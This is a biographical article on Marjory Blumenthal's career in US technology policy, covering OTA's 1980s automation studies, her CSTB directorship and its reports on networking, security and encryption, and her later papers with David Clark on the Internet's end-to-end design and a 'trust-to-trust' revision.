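# Marjory Blumenthal's career in technology policy, from the National Academies to RAND and Carnegie

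## Early work on automation and jobs, 1981 to 1987

Marjory S. Blumenthal is a US specialist in science and technology policy who has advised government and the public on computing for more than four decades. She has worked for a congressional agency, the National Academies, the White House and two think tanks, with periods in business and university administration in between. The Future of Privacy Forum says in its profile *Marjory S. Blumenthal* that she has had a part in over 100 projects on computing, communication and other technologies. She studied in interdisciplinary programs as an undergraduate at Brown University and as a graduate student at Harvard University.

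| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| By 1982 to 1985 | Project director and analyst, Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology from 1972 to 1995 |
| Until 1987 | Manager, General Electric Information Services |
| 1987 to 2003 | Founding executive director, Computer Science and Telecommunications Board (CSTB), National Academies |
| 2003 to 2013 | Associate provost, Georgetown University |
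| 2013 to 2016 | Executive director, President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) |
| From 2016 | Program director, later senior policy researcher, RAND Corporation |
| 2021 to 2022 | Senior fellow and program director, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |

Published biographies differ on when Blumenthal left CSTB and when she joined RAND. The National Academy of Public Administration's profile, *Marjory Blumenthal*, says she left CSTB in 2013 and started at RAND in 2008. The OECD's biography, also titled *Marjory Blumenthal*, says she moved to Georgetown in 2003 and joined RAND in spring 2016. RAND (2016) announced her appointment on 6 June 2016 and listed the White House, Georgetown and CSTB posts as earlier jobs. An employer's dated announcement is better evidence than a list of years in a membership directory, so 2003 and 2016 are almost certainly right. She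 still works for RAND as an adjunct, according to the Quello Center's profile, *Marjory S. Blumenthal*.

Her employers gave advice in different ways. OTA staff studied questions from congressional committees and set out options for Congress. An academy board convenes volunteer experts, who agree on findings that outsiders review before release. The president appoints outside experts to PCAST, and they adopt reports to the president with help from White House staff. Think tank researchers usually publish under their own names.

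In the first three settings a staff director has real influence over framing, evidence and drafting, but the conclusions are not the director's own. OTA's automation study, for example, had an advisory panel of 24 people from companies such as IBM and General Electric, unions including the United Auto Workers, and universities. OTA also sent drafts to internal and external reviewers, a procedure that its advisory council praised in the *Annual Report to the Congress for 1982*. The agency then took sole responsibility for the views in the published report. The findings therefore show what Blumenthal managed and helped to write, but they are only weak evidence of her personal opinions.

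### OTA's study of factory automation

OTA's work on the subject began with a public workshop on robotics in 1981. Blumenthal is on the staff list in OTA's background paper from the workshop, which is dated February 1982. She was at first assistant director of the larger study that followed. Zalman Shaven ran the study from April to August 1982, and she took over in September, according to the staff notes in OTA's interim memorandum, *Automation and the Workplace* (1983).

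The final report, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (April 1984), answered requests from the Joint Economic Committee, the Senate committees on Labor and Human Resources and on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House Subcommittee on Labor Standards. Members of Congress were hearing conflicting predictions that computers would either rescue manufacturers who were losing sales to Japan or cause mass unemployment and make the remaining jobs worse.

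OTA used the term "programmable automation" for computer-controlled tools used in factory design, production and management. Robots were a small part of this family, which also included computer-aided design, machine tools that cut metal according to coded instructions, and "flexible manufacturing systems", in which a central computer controls several workstations and the devices that carry parts between them. Older automation suited a single product made in huge quantities, but a plant could reprogram the new equipment for different products, which made it economical for batches of a few dozen or a few hundred. The new equipment also processed information, so it could take over some of the work of clerks and managers as well as manual workers.

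Blumenthal's project had a staff of five, including her. They and their contractors held workshops on labor markets, the technologies and the industries that sold them. They commissioned 18 case studies, 14 on education and training programs and four on working conditions in automated plants. A survey of education and training added 506 interviews.

### Two ways of forecasting job losses

In the 1983 memorandum, OTA collected several figures from the press for the likely loss of jobs. Thomas Gunn of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, for example, predicted that automation would cut the factory work force by 20 to 25 percent over the next decade. The reasoning behind such figures was harder to find than the figures themselves, and OTA made it a subject of the study.

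On 18 March 1983 a subcommittee of the Joint Economic Committee held a hearing on robotics and employment. John Andelin, the OTA assistant director whose division housed the study, testified for the agency, and Blumenthal attended as project director. The testimony compared two approaches, which OTA called engineering estimates and economic models.

In an engineering estimate, the analyst describes what a machine can do, projects how it will improve, matches those abilities to tasks people perform, and converts the tasks into jobs. For a welding robot, this means counting the welds it can make in a given period and working out how many human welders would make the same number. The same method in reverse gives the number of workers needed to build the robots.

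The method is easy to follow and adjust, and OTA thought it a useful first step. But any error in projecting the technology carries over into the job estimate. The method also tends to assume that employers will replace every worker a machine could replace. At General Electric, an internal study had found it technically possible to replace half of the company's 37,000 assembly workers, but company officials said they had no plans to do so. Firms generally avoid scrapping usable equipment, and part of any reduction comes from workers leaving voluntarily. A welder who also does other tasks is harder to replace than one who only welds. If a cheaper product sells better, a plant may need fewer workers per unit but keep the same total staff.

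OTA did not assume that industries would always adopt automation slowly. The memorandum cited West German printing, where employment fell 21.3 percent between 1970 and 1977 while output per hour rose 43.5 percent.

Economic models estimate the labor each industry needs to meet demand for finished goods. They can therefore include effects that a count of robots misses, such as hiring by equipment makers and their suppliers. *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, a chapter of the 1984 report, singled out work by Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin at New York University as a major advance. Leontief and Duchin used input-output analysis, which tracks what each industry buys from the others, and concluded that computerization was unlikely to cause significant unemployment before 2000, provided that workers could meet the changing demand for skills.

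The main weakness of this approach was the data. A model needs figures on how many workers of each occupation an industry uses per unit of output, and early users of the new equipment had produced few of them. Official job classifications were also out of date. The government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, last revised in 1977, had no entry for a robot technician. Leontief and Duchin themselves wanted further work on changes in materials, trade and how extensively factories linked their machines together. OTA concluded that the evidence could support claims about the direction of change, but not precise totals.

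Forecasts of total job losses from automation depended heavily on their assumptions. One forecast of the period put losses at up to 4 million by 1990. The Robot Institute of America believed that fewer than 5,000 robots were at work in the United States in 1981, while US metalworking plants alone had more than 2.5 million machine tools, or over 500 for every robot. Car industry sources estimated that each robot eliminated 1.7 jobs. At that rate, 4 million losses would require about 2.4 million robots, so the number in use would have had to roughly double every year for nine years. This is only a rough check, because other kinds of automation also displace workers, but the forecast required equipment to spread much faster than anyone had yet seen.

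### The conclusions of 1984

One of the three themes of OTA's final report was that programmable automation was powerful but "not a panacea for problems in manufacturing". US companies had put little effort into their production processes for decades, and OTA wanted managers to look at product design, inventories, job design and labor relations along with equipment. The automation experts its staff consulted cited organizational problems more often than technical ones. In several cases, a company studied whether to automate, found better ways to design or make its product, and bought no automated equipment. Savings on materials and inventory often mattered more than savings on labor.

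OTA judged that automation would not massively change national employment during the rest of the 1980s, mainly because employment in an industry depended more on how much it produced than on the tools it used. Use of the technology was also still limited, much of it was immature, and the labor force was going to grow more slowly. In the long term, OTA considered the potential effect on the number and kind of jobs "enormous", and it urged government, educators and industry to begin planning for it.

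Local job losses could also be severe even if the national average was mild. OTA expected particular trouble in the East North Central and Middle Atlantic regions, where metalworking was concentrated. It foresaw rising demand for engineers, technicians and mechanics, and falling demand for machine operators, laborers and clerks. This was a concern partly because far more people worked in the shrinking occupations. In 1980 US manufacturers employed about 1.4 million engineers, technicians and maintenance mechanics, and about 10.4 million operatives and laborers, half of the manufacturing work force. Few displaced workers could expect to find jobs with the makers of automated equipment, since those firms employed few production workers and OTA expected them to create fewer jobs than their customers would cut.

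The remaining theme was the quality of work, which OTA considered significant and largely neglected. In its case-study plants, skilled operators who ran computer-controlled machine tools but did not write the programs found the work less challenging than running conventional machines. Some maintenance workers were under heavy stress because every hour of downtime was expensive. Yet robots could take over dangerous tasks, and managers could use the equipment to give workers more varied jobs. OTA attributed the outcome to choices by managers and designers. It thought the technology might justify a larger break with past federal policy on working conditions than in any other area.

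OTA described four strategies for Congress: leave existing policy alone, promote the technology, put education, working conditions and job creation first, or combine technology and human resources. Promotion alone might help US firms compete but worsen unemployment. A policy aimed only at workers might leave industry behind its foreign rivals. The combined strategy addressed both problems but required coordinating many federal activities. OTA did not formally choose a strategy, but it leaned toward the combined one, arguing that a successful policy had to connect several areas. Of roughly $80 million in federal funding for automation research in fiscal year 1984, military agencies had about $64 million, and research on working conditions received very little.

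US manufacturing employment was consistent with OTA's expectation of no national collapse in factory jobs during the 1980s. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures put it at about 17.0 million in 1983 and 17.7 million in 1990. That comparison is somewhat favorable to OTA, because 1983 was a poor year for industry after a deep recession. From the 1979 average of about 19.4 million, employment had fallen by around 1.7 million in 1990. Even if automation had caused all of that net decline, which is implausible given the growth of imports, the loss would be less than half of the 4 million in the alarming forecast. In 1992, the end of Gunn's decade, manufacturing employment was only about 3 percent below its 1982 level. These totals cannot isolate the effect of automation, because employment also depended on demand, as OTA had explained.

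### Signed papers and the move to offices

Blumenthal presented the employment material under her own name in *Programmable Automation and the Workplace* (1984), a paper written for a technical symposium in Arlington and published that August. She drew on OTA's analysis and, like the agency, focused on how and where automation would affect the work force. Blumenthal (1985) then covered the same subject, under the same title, in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, a journal for engineers interested in the social side of their work.

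These papers are better evidence of her own views than the OTA report, since she chose to put her name to the argument. They do not establish that her position was independent of the agency's, because she was still on its staff and was explaining a study she had just directed. Also in 1985, she and Jim Dray, the project's research assistant, published "The Automated Factory: Vision and Reality" in *Technology Review*. A National Academies bibliography on manufacturing lists the article.

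Her last known OTA study was *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (December 1985), which applied the earlier questions about factories to offices, where about 45 million Americans worked. Vary Coates directed the study, and Blumenthal was one of the analysts. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources and the House Committee on Education and Labor had asked how computers would affect the number of office jobs, skills and the quality of working life. The study also covered data security, office work from home, the transfer of office work overseas, and the effects on women and minorities. It was directly linked to the earlier project, in which OTA had found that salaried and white-collar staff would form a growing share of manufacturing employment. As with factories, OTA made no simple prediction of job losses. It expected computers to let each office worker handle more information,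 but also to make information cheaper and so increase demand for it, and employment would depend on the balance between the two.

Blumenthal left OTA in 1985, according to the National Academy of Public Administration. Until 1987 she was a manager at General Electric Information Services, which sold computing and network services to businesses.

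## Building and running the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, 1987 to 2003

In 1987 Blumenthal moved from General Electric to the National Research Council (NRC), which runs the National Academies' advisory studies. She led the staff of its new board on computing for 16 years, longer than she held any other post.

The NRC had set up the board in 1986 because it feared the United States was losing its lead in computing, above all to Japan. Joseph Traub, a Columbia University computer scientist and the board's first chair, quoted the opening of the press release in *From Infoware to Infowar* (Traub, 1997): "U.S. leadership in computer research and manufacturing has been seriously eroded." He recalled particular anxiety about chips, artificial intelligence and software. US chip makers were losing 3 to 4 percent of market share a year in the mid-1980s, and the board had heard that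 programs from Japanese software factories contained unusually few errors.

At its first meeting, on 7 and 8 May 1986, the Computer Science and Technology Board (CSTB), as it was then, heard from a congressional committee chairman, the acting White House science adviser and officials of three agencies that paid for computing research. It chose six national issues:

1. Competitiveness: how to keep US computing ahead of foreign rivals.
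2. Talent: how to train more Americans to doctoral level in computing, and how to prepare high school graduates for computers at work.
3. Scope and support: what the field would become in the 1990s, and how to sustain it on tight federal research budgets.
4. Supercomputers: how to exploit them and keep the US lead in making them.
5. Software: how to produce reliable programs economically.
6. Infrastructure: what national networks and electronic libraries the country would need.

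NRC boards seldom dealt with policy at the time, but this one did from the start. It also continued after the fear that had prompted its creation faded. By 1996 the United States and Japan each had about 40 percent of the world semiconductor market, and networks had become a much larger part of the board's work.

### Founding, hiring and a change of name

RAND has called Blumenthal CSTB's "founding executive director", which probably means that she was the first person to run the board's staff for any length of time. She did not set up the board and was still at General Electric when it first met. She had joined by July 1988, when the board published its first major study, which names her as staff director with two colleagues.

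In *An interview with Joseph F. Traub* (Haigh, 2005), the board's chair described its founding. Frank Press, president of the National Academy of Sciences, asked Traub to form the board after two earlier attempts had failed. One of these was presumably the Computer Science and Engineering Board of the 1970s. Traub thought they had failed partly for lack of money, since NRC boards must raise their own. He therefore set three tests for a new study. The subject had to matter nationally, at least one customer had to be willing to pay, and the board had to be able to name a suitable chair. He wanted a paying customer because someone who had paid for advice might follow it.

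Traub hired Blumenthal and recruited about 20 board members, half from universities and half from industry. He credited the board's success partly to her and the members. She also had a formal role in fund-raising. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a National Science Foundation (NSF) award supporting CSTB under her name.

Press was unhappy with the NRC's separate telecommunications board and asked Traub to take over its subject. Traub and Blumenthal decided to change "Technology" to "Telecommunications" in the name, which kept the initials and let the board continue using its stationery. The board became the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board in September 1990.

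### How a consensus study worked

CSTB mainly produced consensus studies, which are reports agreed on by committees of volunteer experts. The front matter of *Computers at Risk* (1991), the National Research Council's study of computer security, records most of the steps in producing one.

In autumn 1988 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked CSTB to examine the security of the country's computing and communications systems. The NRC's Governing Board, whose members come from the academies' councils, approved the project, and DARPA paid for it under a contract. David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the committee, which had 16 members from companies and universities. He and Blumenthal later wrote a 2001 paper on Internet design.

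The committee met six times between May 1989 and July 1990. Officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies briefed the committee and answered questions, and 30 corporate security officers took part in a survey about the products they preferred. Ten anonymous reviewers then sent hundreds of suggestions and criticisms on an early draft. The first printing came out in December 1990, a little over two years after DARPA's request.

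A staff director helps a sponsor turn a general worry into a question a committee can answer, looks for money, suggests members, plans the meetings and works on the text. The committee decides on the findings and recommendations and remains responsible for the content after review. Clark thanked Blumenthal and three colleagues for "substantial intellectual contributions" to the security report as well as for administrative help, which is good evidence that she affected its argument.

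The NRC's leadership was responsible for defending CSTB's reports after publication. CSTB's *Computing the Future* (1992) urged academic computer scientists to broaden their field, and some of them circulated a petition to withdraw it, calling it "misleading and even harmful" as a research agenda. Kaufman reported in *NRC Report Sparks Debate Among Computer Scientists* that Press, the NRC chairman, refused to consider any major changes.

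The procedure was slow and encouraged caution. Board members and officials discussed both problems at CSTB's tenth anniversary symposium in May 1996, in a session published as *Linking the CSTB Community to the Federal Government* (Nelson, Nelson and colleagues, 1997). Edward Feigenbaum, a founding board member, complained that the academies were unwilling to say anything that would make people bristle. He pointed out that in the time it took to produce one CSTB report, the World Wide Web and the Mosaic browser had appeared and Mosaic had gained a million users. Howard Frank of DARPA gave an example of the caution, saying that another NRC committee had wanted to call its report *The Emerging Crisis in the Telecommunications System*, but it was published as *The Growing Vulnerability of the Public Switched Networks*.

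William Wulf, who had succeeded Traub as chair, said he kept pressing the staff about delays. Some delays came before a study began, while the board waited for a contract. Paul Young of NSF wanted reports in half the time, but he also valued a group that thought carefully in a city where officials made much policy "by the close of business today".

### A network for researchers, 1988

*Toward a National Research Network* was the board's first major study. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had proposed a fast national network for scientists. In July 1987 Gordon Bell, who chaired a federal subcommittee on networking, asked CSTB to review whether the network was technically feasible, whether researchers would find it useful, and which developments in computing might affect it. NSF funded the study, and Leonard Kleinrock of the University of California, Los Angeles, chaired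 the 18-member committee. Blumenthal was staff director of both the committee and the board, according to the National Academies.

The National Research Network Review Committee strongly supported the idea. Researchers had powerful workstations but could not easily connect them to supercomputers, databases or one another, because the existing networks were fragmented and overloaded. The White House plan had three phases: link those networks in the late 1980s, extend service to more institutions in the early 1990s, and greatly increase speed in the late 1990s. The committee judged that the first two phases needed mostly existing technology and good management, but that the third needed a new research program, which had to start at once.

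Much of the advice concerned money and administration. The committee wanted a cheap basic service for electronic mail, with higher charges for more demanding uses. Free service would encourage overloading, but scientists used to free networks would resist paying, so the committee proposed earmarked funds, perhaps as vouchers that researchers could spend on whichever network service they chose. It wanted a research executive from the private sector to run the network day to day. It also wanted the government to build on commercial networks and plan for industry to eventually take over at least part of the system.

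Michael Nelson, then on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, organized a hearing on computer networks for Senator Al Gore, with Kleinrock as lead witness. Nelson told the 1996 symposium that he had copied large portions of the report into the briefing memo for senators and other parts into the bill he was drafting for Gore. He was later the lead Senate staff member on the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, which authorized a research program of about $1 billion, according to the speakers' biographies in the National Research Council's *Defining a Decade* (1997).

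Nelson was speaking at a celebration of the board, so his general praise is somewhat less reliable. His account of copying the text is more credible because it is specific and he did the copying himself. It shows that the committee's wording reached a draft bill, but not how much of it survived three years of revision. The committee was reviewing a plan the administration already had, so the network idea did not originate with CSTB. The committee's advice on industry matched later events, as NSF retired its backbone network in 1995 and commercial companies took over the traffic.

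### Computer security, 1991

Traub had worried since 1985 that an enemy could attack the country's information systems, but he kept the subject off the 1986 list because he feared publicity would do more harm than good. The board took it up three years later at DARPA's request. Blumenthal was again staff director of both the committee and the board.

DARPA wanted a research and policy agenda that would make US computing more trustworthy by the end of the century. The National Research Council committee described insecurity as a market failure as well as a technical problem. Programmers already knew how to build many safeguards, but most buyers could not judge whether a product was secure, so sellers had little reason to improve security. A careful buyer might also be connected to a careless one, which the committee compared to living near a polluting factory. Federal programs had not solved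 these problems. They concentrated on keeping data secret and paid little attention to preventing improper changes to data or keeping systems available, which mattered more to many businesses.

The committee made recommendations in six areas:

- A common set of security principles for designing, using and managing systems.
- Immediate steps by users and vendors, such as forming emergency response teams and shipping products with security features already switched on.
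- A central record of security incidents, with education for the public.
- Clearer export rules for secure systems, and a review of whether to relax controls on products that used the Data Encryption Standard, the government's approved method of encryption.
- A comprehensive research program.
- A private, nonprofit Information Security Foundation, preferably with a charter from Congress, to carry out much of the rest.

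Congress never chartered the foundation, which the committee had considered the best way to carry out its other proposals. Security professionals did act on the proposal for common principles, forming a committee to draft them in 1992. In 1996 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a federal guide with a similar purpose, *Generally Accepted Principles and Practices for Securing Information Technology Systems*. In 2002 CSTB found in *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* that ordinary security practice was still far worse than known methods allowed.

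### Encryption policy, 1996

Clark's committee had wanted to publish an unclassified report, which limited how far it could examine a conflict inside the government. Some agencies wanted strong security for American systems, and others wanted to be able to read the communications of criminals and foreign powers. That conflict became public in 1993, when the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with keys that the government could obtain with legal authority. Later that year Congress asked the NRC for a full study of encryption policy.

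Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago and former deputy secretary of state, chaired the committee. Its 16 members included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former attorney general, and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. Herbert Lin directed the study, and Blumenthal directed the board. The study was politically awkward, and Traub reminded the symposium audience how difficult it had been to conduct.

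In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the committee concluded that wider use of encryption would on balance benefit the country, even though it would hinder some investigations. It opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption within the United States. It thought the government should try systems with recoverable keys itself before promoting them to others. It also held that the public could debate the main questions without secret information, which contradicted a common official argument.

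The committee wanted to relax export controls gradually without abolishing them. At the time, companies could easily export most products with keys of up to 40 bits. The committee proposed allowing easy export of products that used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key would have to search 65,536 times as many with 56 bits as with 40.

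Michael Nelson, by then at the White House, predicted just before publication that the report would influence decisions the government was about to make. Policy then moved in the direction the report had recommended. In January 1997 the administration began a two-year period in which companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems with recoverable keys. The committee had not wanted that condition for products of that strength. In 2000 the administration removed most of the remaining limits on commercial products. Software companies, civil liberties groups, lawsuits and members of Congress were all pressing for the same change, so it is hard to say how much the report contributed. It probably helped by giving critics of the export limits support from a committee that nobody could dismiss as ignorant of intelligence work.

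### Computing and the arts, 2003

*Beyond Productivity* examined how computing and creative work in art, design, music and film could benefit each other, a subject far from the board's concerns in 1986. Several of the board's earlier studies had dealt with the economic value of computers, including a 1995 report on manufacturing, Blumenthal's old subject at OTA. William Mitchell, dean of architecture at MIT, chaired the new committee, and the Rockefeller Foundation funded its work.

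The committee argued that artists could raise new research questions for computer scientists because they made demands that existing tools could not meet. But academic departments and funding programs tended to separate the two groups, and specialists on both sides might consider a joint project weak. The committee recommended that universities make room for joint work in their courses and in their decisions about careers, and that government agencies and foundations fund it regularly without requiring a definite result in advance.

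Blumenthal edited the report with Mitchell and Alan Inouye of the CSTB staff. It is the only one of the four studies described here that lists her as an editor, and it is the best evidence of her direct work on a text. In 2007, NSF opened a program called CreativeIT to fund research on creativity and computing. The program fit the committee's advice, but its link to the report is looser than the one Nelson described for the 1988 report.

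### Sponsors with a stake in the advice

CSTB needed money for individual studies and also "core" money for its general work. In 1997 its core sponsors, as the National Research Council's *Defining a Decade* (1997) listed them, were seven federal bodies and seven companies:

| Federal sponsors | Company sponsors |
|---|---|
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Apple Computer |
| DARPA | AT&T Laboratories |
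| Department of Energy | Digital Equipment Corporation |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration | Hewlett-Packard |
| National Library of Medicine | Intel |
| National Science Foundation | Lucent Technologies |
| Office of Naval Research | Motorola |

All of them had an interest in what the board said about research budgets, networks or the computer industry. Some also had employees on the board. In 1997 its members included people from AT&T, Hewlett-Packard and Intel. Individual studies could raise the same concern. NSF paid for the 1988 review of a network in which it would have a central role, and the committee that favored using commercial networks included people from AT&T Bell Laboratories, Pacific Bell and IBM. The National Research Council's *Making IT Better* (2000), a report on expanding computing research, lists Lucent's chief technology officer, Robert Martin, as a member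 of its committee.

University researchers had a stake too, because they depended on federal grants. The Computing Research Association's *1992 CRA Distinguished Service Award* praised Traub for making CSTB "a major policy voice for the computing research community". Speaking for a community is a different job from giving the government impartial advice about it. Traub's board knew that starting with a study of its own field would look self-serving, so it put one off until it had published on other national issues.

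The National Research Council (NRC) replied that it chose committee members for competence and balance, had outsiders review each report and did not speak for its sponsors. The NRC's *What Is CSTB?* (2003) also said that committee members had no direct financial interests in their topics. Since December 1997, stricter federal law has required the academies to publish the names of committee members for comment, disclose any conflict of interest they consider unavoidable, open information-gathering meetings to the public and name the reviewers of finished reports.

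Wulf said that core funding let the board start work before a contract arrived. Alberts (1997), in *Letter from Dr. Bruce Alberts, President, National Academy of Sciences*, praised the board's tradition of generating its own project ideas, which would be hard to maintain if all its funding were tied to specific questions. Having 14 core sponsors also made it hard for any one of them to control the program.

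These safeguards protected a study's conclusions better than they ensured a neutral choice of subjects. The encryption report is the best evidence that they worked, because the committee rejected important parts of the administration's policy even though the Defense Department helped pay for the study. But a question that no agency, company or foundation wanted to pay for was unlikely to get a full study. When Traub returned as chair, he was still asking for names of possible funders along with study ideas, "since all studies have to be funded" (Traub 2005, *Computer Science and Telecommunications Board*). Blumenthal therefore had to build a program around what sponsors would support.

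### The program in 2003

Blumenthal also worked to get finished reports read. At the 1996 symposium, Michael Nelson gave her part of the credit for putting CSTB's work on the Web, where foreign officials were finding it. He said she and her staff were increasingly visiting policymakers to explain why a particular chapter mattered to them. He expected demand for the board's work to grow because Congress had closed OTA the year before.

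Her staff grew from two people in 1988 to seven in 1991 and eight in 1997. David Nelson of the Department of Energy counted more than 40 projects between 1987 and the symposium, with three to five substantial publications a year. At that rate, the board would have produced roughly 50 to 80 publications by 2003. Its recent subjects in 2003 included broadband, digital copyright, online pornography and young people, counterterrorism, and the future of the Library of Congress. Federal agencies and Congress still requested most of the work.

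Blumenthal left in 2003 to become an associate provost at Georgetown University. Charles Brownstein succeeded her as executive director.

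## Georgetown and the White House science council, 2003 to 2016

Blumenthal joined Georgetown as an associate provost, a management role under the university's chief academic officer. She developed academic strategy, promoted innovation and encouraged research, according to the OECD's biography. She also led an initiative in the sciences, work that RAND later described as building a science research agenda. Published accounts give no details of its results.

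The post left her time to teach cybersecurity, cloud computing and Internet policy, the subjects listed in the Quello Center's profile. She also did research and published it under her own name.

Her main line of argument began shortly before the move, in a paper on the changing design of the Internet that she wrote at CSTB with David Clark, the MIT computer scientist who had chaired the board's security committee. They released a version in September 2000 and published it in 2001 in the first issue of *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology*. The paper dealt with a principle that Clark had helped formulate almost 20 years earlier.

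### The end-to-end argument

Network designers have to decide which jobs the network should do and which to leave to the computers attached to it. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, proposed that a function belongs with the programs at the two ends if it needs their knowledge to work completely and correctly. The network may do part of the job to improve performance, but those programs must still do the rest.

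Their main example was a program that moves a file from computer A to computer B without damage:

1. The program reads the file from A's disk.
2. Communications software on A splits the file into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. Software on B takes the data out of the packets and hands it to the program.
5. The program writes the file to B's disk.

A's disk may return wrong data. Software on either computer may make a copying error, and a processor or memory chip may fail briefly. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet. Either computer may crash partway through.

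A perfectly reliable network would remove only the packet errors, so the program would still need its own check. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short value that depends on the file's whole contents. A compares this with the checksum of the original and starts again if they differ. The check catches errors from every source, including the network, so a guarantee from the network doesn't make the result any more correct.

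Saltzer and colleagues described a case at MIT in which programmers had relied on the network instead. The network checked packets as they traveled between gateways, but not while a gateway was storing them. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files with old printed listings and correct them by hand.

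Network reliability still matters under the rule. Suppose a network loses one packet in 100 and the program checks only the finished file. A file of 100 packets would arrive intact about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A file of 1,000 packets would take about 23,000 attempts on average. Some error correction inside the network is clearly worthwhile, but how much to include is a question of performance.

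The principle also had an economic effect. A network that carries packets regardless of their purpose lets anyone invent an application and run it on computers at the edge without asking the network's operators to change anything, which is how the Web spread.

### Pressures on the design

Clark and Blumenthal warned in *Rethinking the Design of the Internet* (2000) that new demands on the Internet could undermine this arrangement. They were concerned about four changes that each gave someone a reason to put functions inside the network.

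The most basic change was the loss of trust among users. The early Internet had served a fairly small research community, whose members mostly wanted the same things from it. By 2000 it also connected strangers, some of whom sent junk mail or attacked other people's computers. Organizations responded with firewalls, which block suspicious traffic between their machines and the rest of the Internet.

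Internet service providers had commercial reasons to depart from the Internet's original design, which treated all applications alike. Plain packet delivery differs little between companies, so providers wanted to sell something distinctive, such as better delivery of audio and video. A provider that has paid for such a feature may prefer to keep it for its own customers and partners.

Governments wanted to intercept messages, restrict content and collect taxes. Two people who want a private conversation will not install a wiretap on their own computers, so officials usually have to put the wiretap somewhere between them.

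New users were also less expert. Researchers could install and maintain their own software, but many consumers just wanted their applications to work. Having a provider run a service for them was often easier.

Clark and Blumenthal thought the most important thing the Internet might lose was its ability to support applications that nobody had anticipated. A device designed around existing applications may block or mishandle one it does not recognize. The inventor then needs many network operators to cooperate before anyone can try it. Clark and Blumenthal did not want to ban every function inside the network, and they considered laws as well as technical remedies.

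Later experience partly supports the warning. Firewalls and devices that let several computers share one address made direct connections between home computers difficult, and developers often disguised new traffic as ordinary Web traffic to get it through. Yet video calls, streaming and many other new services still spread widely.

### From location to trust

In *The end-to-end argument and application design* (2011), Clark and Blumenthal took up a question the original principle had left open. Saltzer and colleagues had divided a system into the communications network and "the rest", and treated the rest as the endpoints. By 2011 many applications also depended on servers that belonged to other companies. These servers are computers attached to the network, so a purist could count them as part of "the rest" and see no conflict with the principle. But a critic could take them as proof that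 the principle was dead, because they are not the ends of the communication.

To resolve this, the authors changed the file-transfer example. A woman in St. Louis wants to move a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She asks each computer for a checksum and compares the two. The computers are the ends of the data's path, but they are only her agents. Her check can fail, because a computer could corrupt the file and still report the checksum of the correct version. However careful she is, she has to trust some part of the system. The 1984 paper had assumed that the endpoints were reliable and trusted each other.

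Clark and Blumenthal therefore proposed a "trust-to-trust argument", under which a function should be located "at a point where it can be trusted to do its job", whether or not that point is an endpoint. The people or organizations using the application decide what to trust. Trust here is broader than technical reliability, since a server may work perfectly while its operator pursues interests opposed to the user's.

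Users can delegate functions to servers they trust, and the paper treats a user's computer and those servers as a single, larger endpoint. Two people who distrust each other can bring in a third party that both trust. eBay plays this role for buyers and sellers. A credit card company does too, even though the messages between customer and shop need not pass through its computers.

The proposal depends heavily on users being able to leave a provider they distrust, as they can in a competitive market. Employees who must use their company's mail server, customers of a monopoly, and citizens whose government controls the available services do not have that choice. They may still trust the service, but their use of it is not evidence that they do.

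### E-mail as a test case

E-mail never fit the 1984 rule neatly. A message goes to the sender's server, then to the recipient's server and then to the recipient, with no end-to-end confirmation. Designers chose this system because the sender's and recipient's computers might never be online at the same time. It works because mail server operators are expected to make each stage very reliable.

The revised principle handles this well and also explains why providers filter junk mail and viruses on their servers. A server can compare messages sent to many people and stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable computer. If users trust the provider, the server is a sensible place for the filter.

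Clark and Blumenthal also described a volunteer in Africa whose mail server often crashed or lost messages. The users could not switch servers because of their provider's rules and prices, so they rebuilt an end-to-end check by hand, numbering their messages in the subject line and acknowledging each number by return mail. This is only one anecdote, but it is what the revised principle would predict.

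E-mail also shows where the principle gives less guidance. Someone may trust a provider to deliver mail and remove junk but not to read private messages. Encryption between sender and recipient would keep the messages private but prevent the provider's filter from examining their contents. The user has to decide whether privacy or filtering matters more, and knowing whom to trust for each function does not settle that.

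Trust is also hard for an engineer to observe, because habit can look the same from the outside. The authors acknowledged that most people rely on their provider's domain name servers, which influence where their traffic goes, without considering whether this is wise. The original rule was easier to apply in the cases it covered, because an engineer can test whether a checksum matches.

### Objections to the revision

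The loss of trust was already a familiar argument against the original principle. A discussion of Internet architecture published by Stanford Law School lists it, along with growth and commercialization, among the challenges that make network engineers ask whether the principle still makes sense.

Defenders of the principle replied that a simple network made sense because no one could predict how it would be used, whether or not its users were friendly. In the 1970s, people mainly wanted networks for using distant computers and moving files, and a network designed for those uses would have suited the Web badly. Special functions for today's popular applications also burden everyone else and let whoever controls them block something new. Defenders considered the trust-to-trust argument risky because almost any company in the middle of the network can present itself as trustworthy.

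Clark and Blumenthal's partial answer was to keep the original argument for the lower level, where servers and users' computers exchange packets, and apply the new one to the structure of applications. An intermediary that a provider forces on its customers would fail their test unless the customers really trusted it. This approach protects new applications from network operators, but it offers less protection from large companies that users have chosen freely. Clark and Blumenthal noted that Facebook had already replaced e-mail for many people. Anyone who leaves such a service may lose contact with friends who stay, so the choice becomes less free over time.

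Security engineers had a different reason to keep functions at the ends. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the Internet's technical standards, held that widespread attacks increased the need for secure protocols on users' own machines. Others complained that end-to-end encryption helped harmful software spread by hiding it from filters. Clark and Blumenthal answered that defenses against bad actors are consistent with the end-to-end argument once it is stated in terms of trust.

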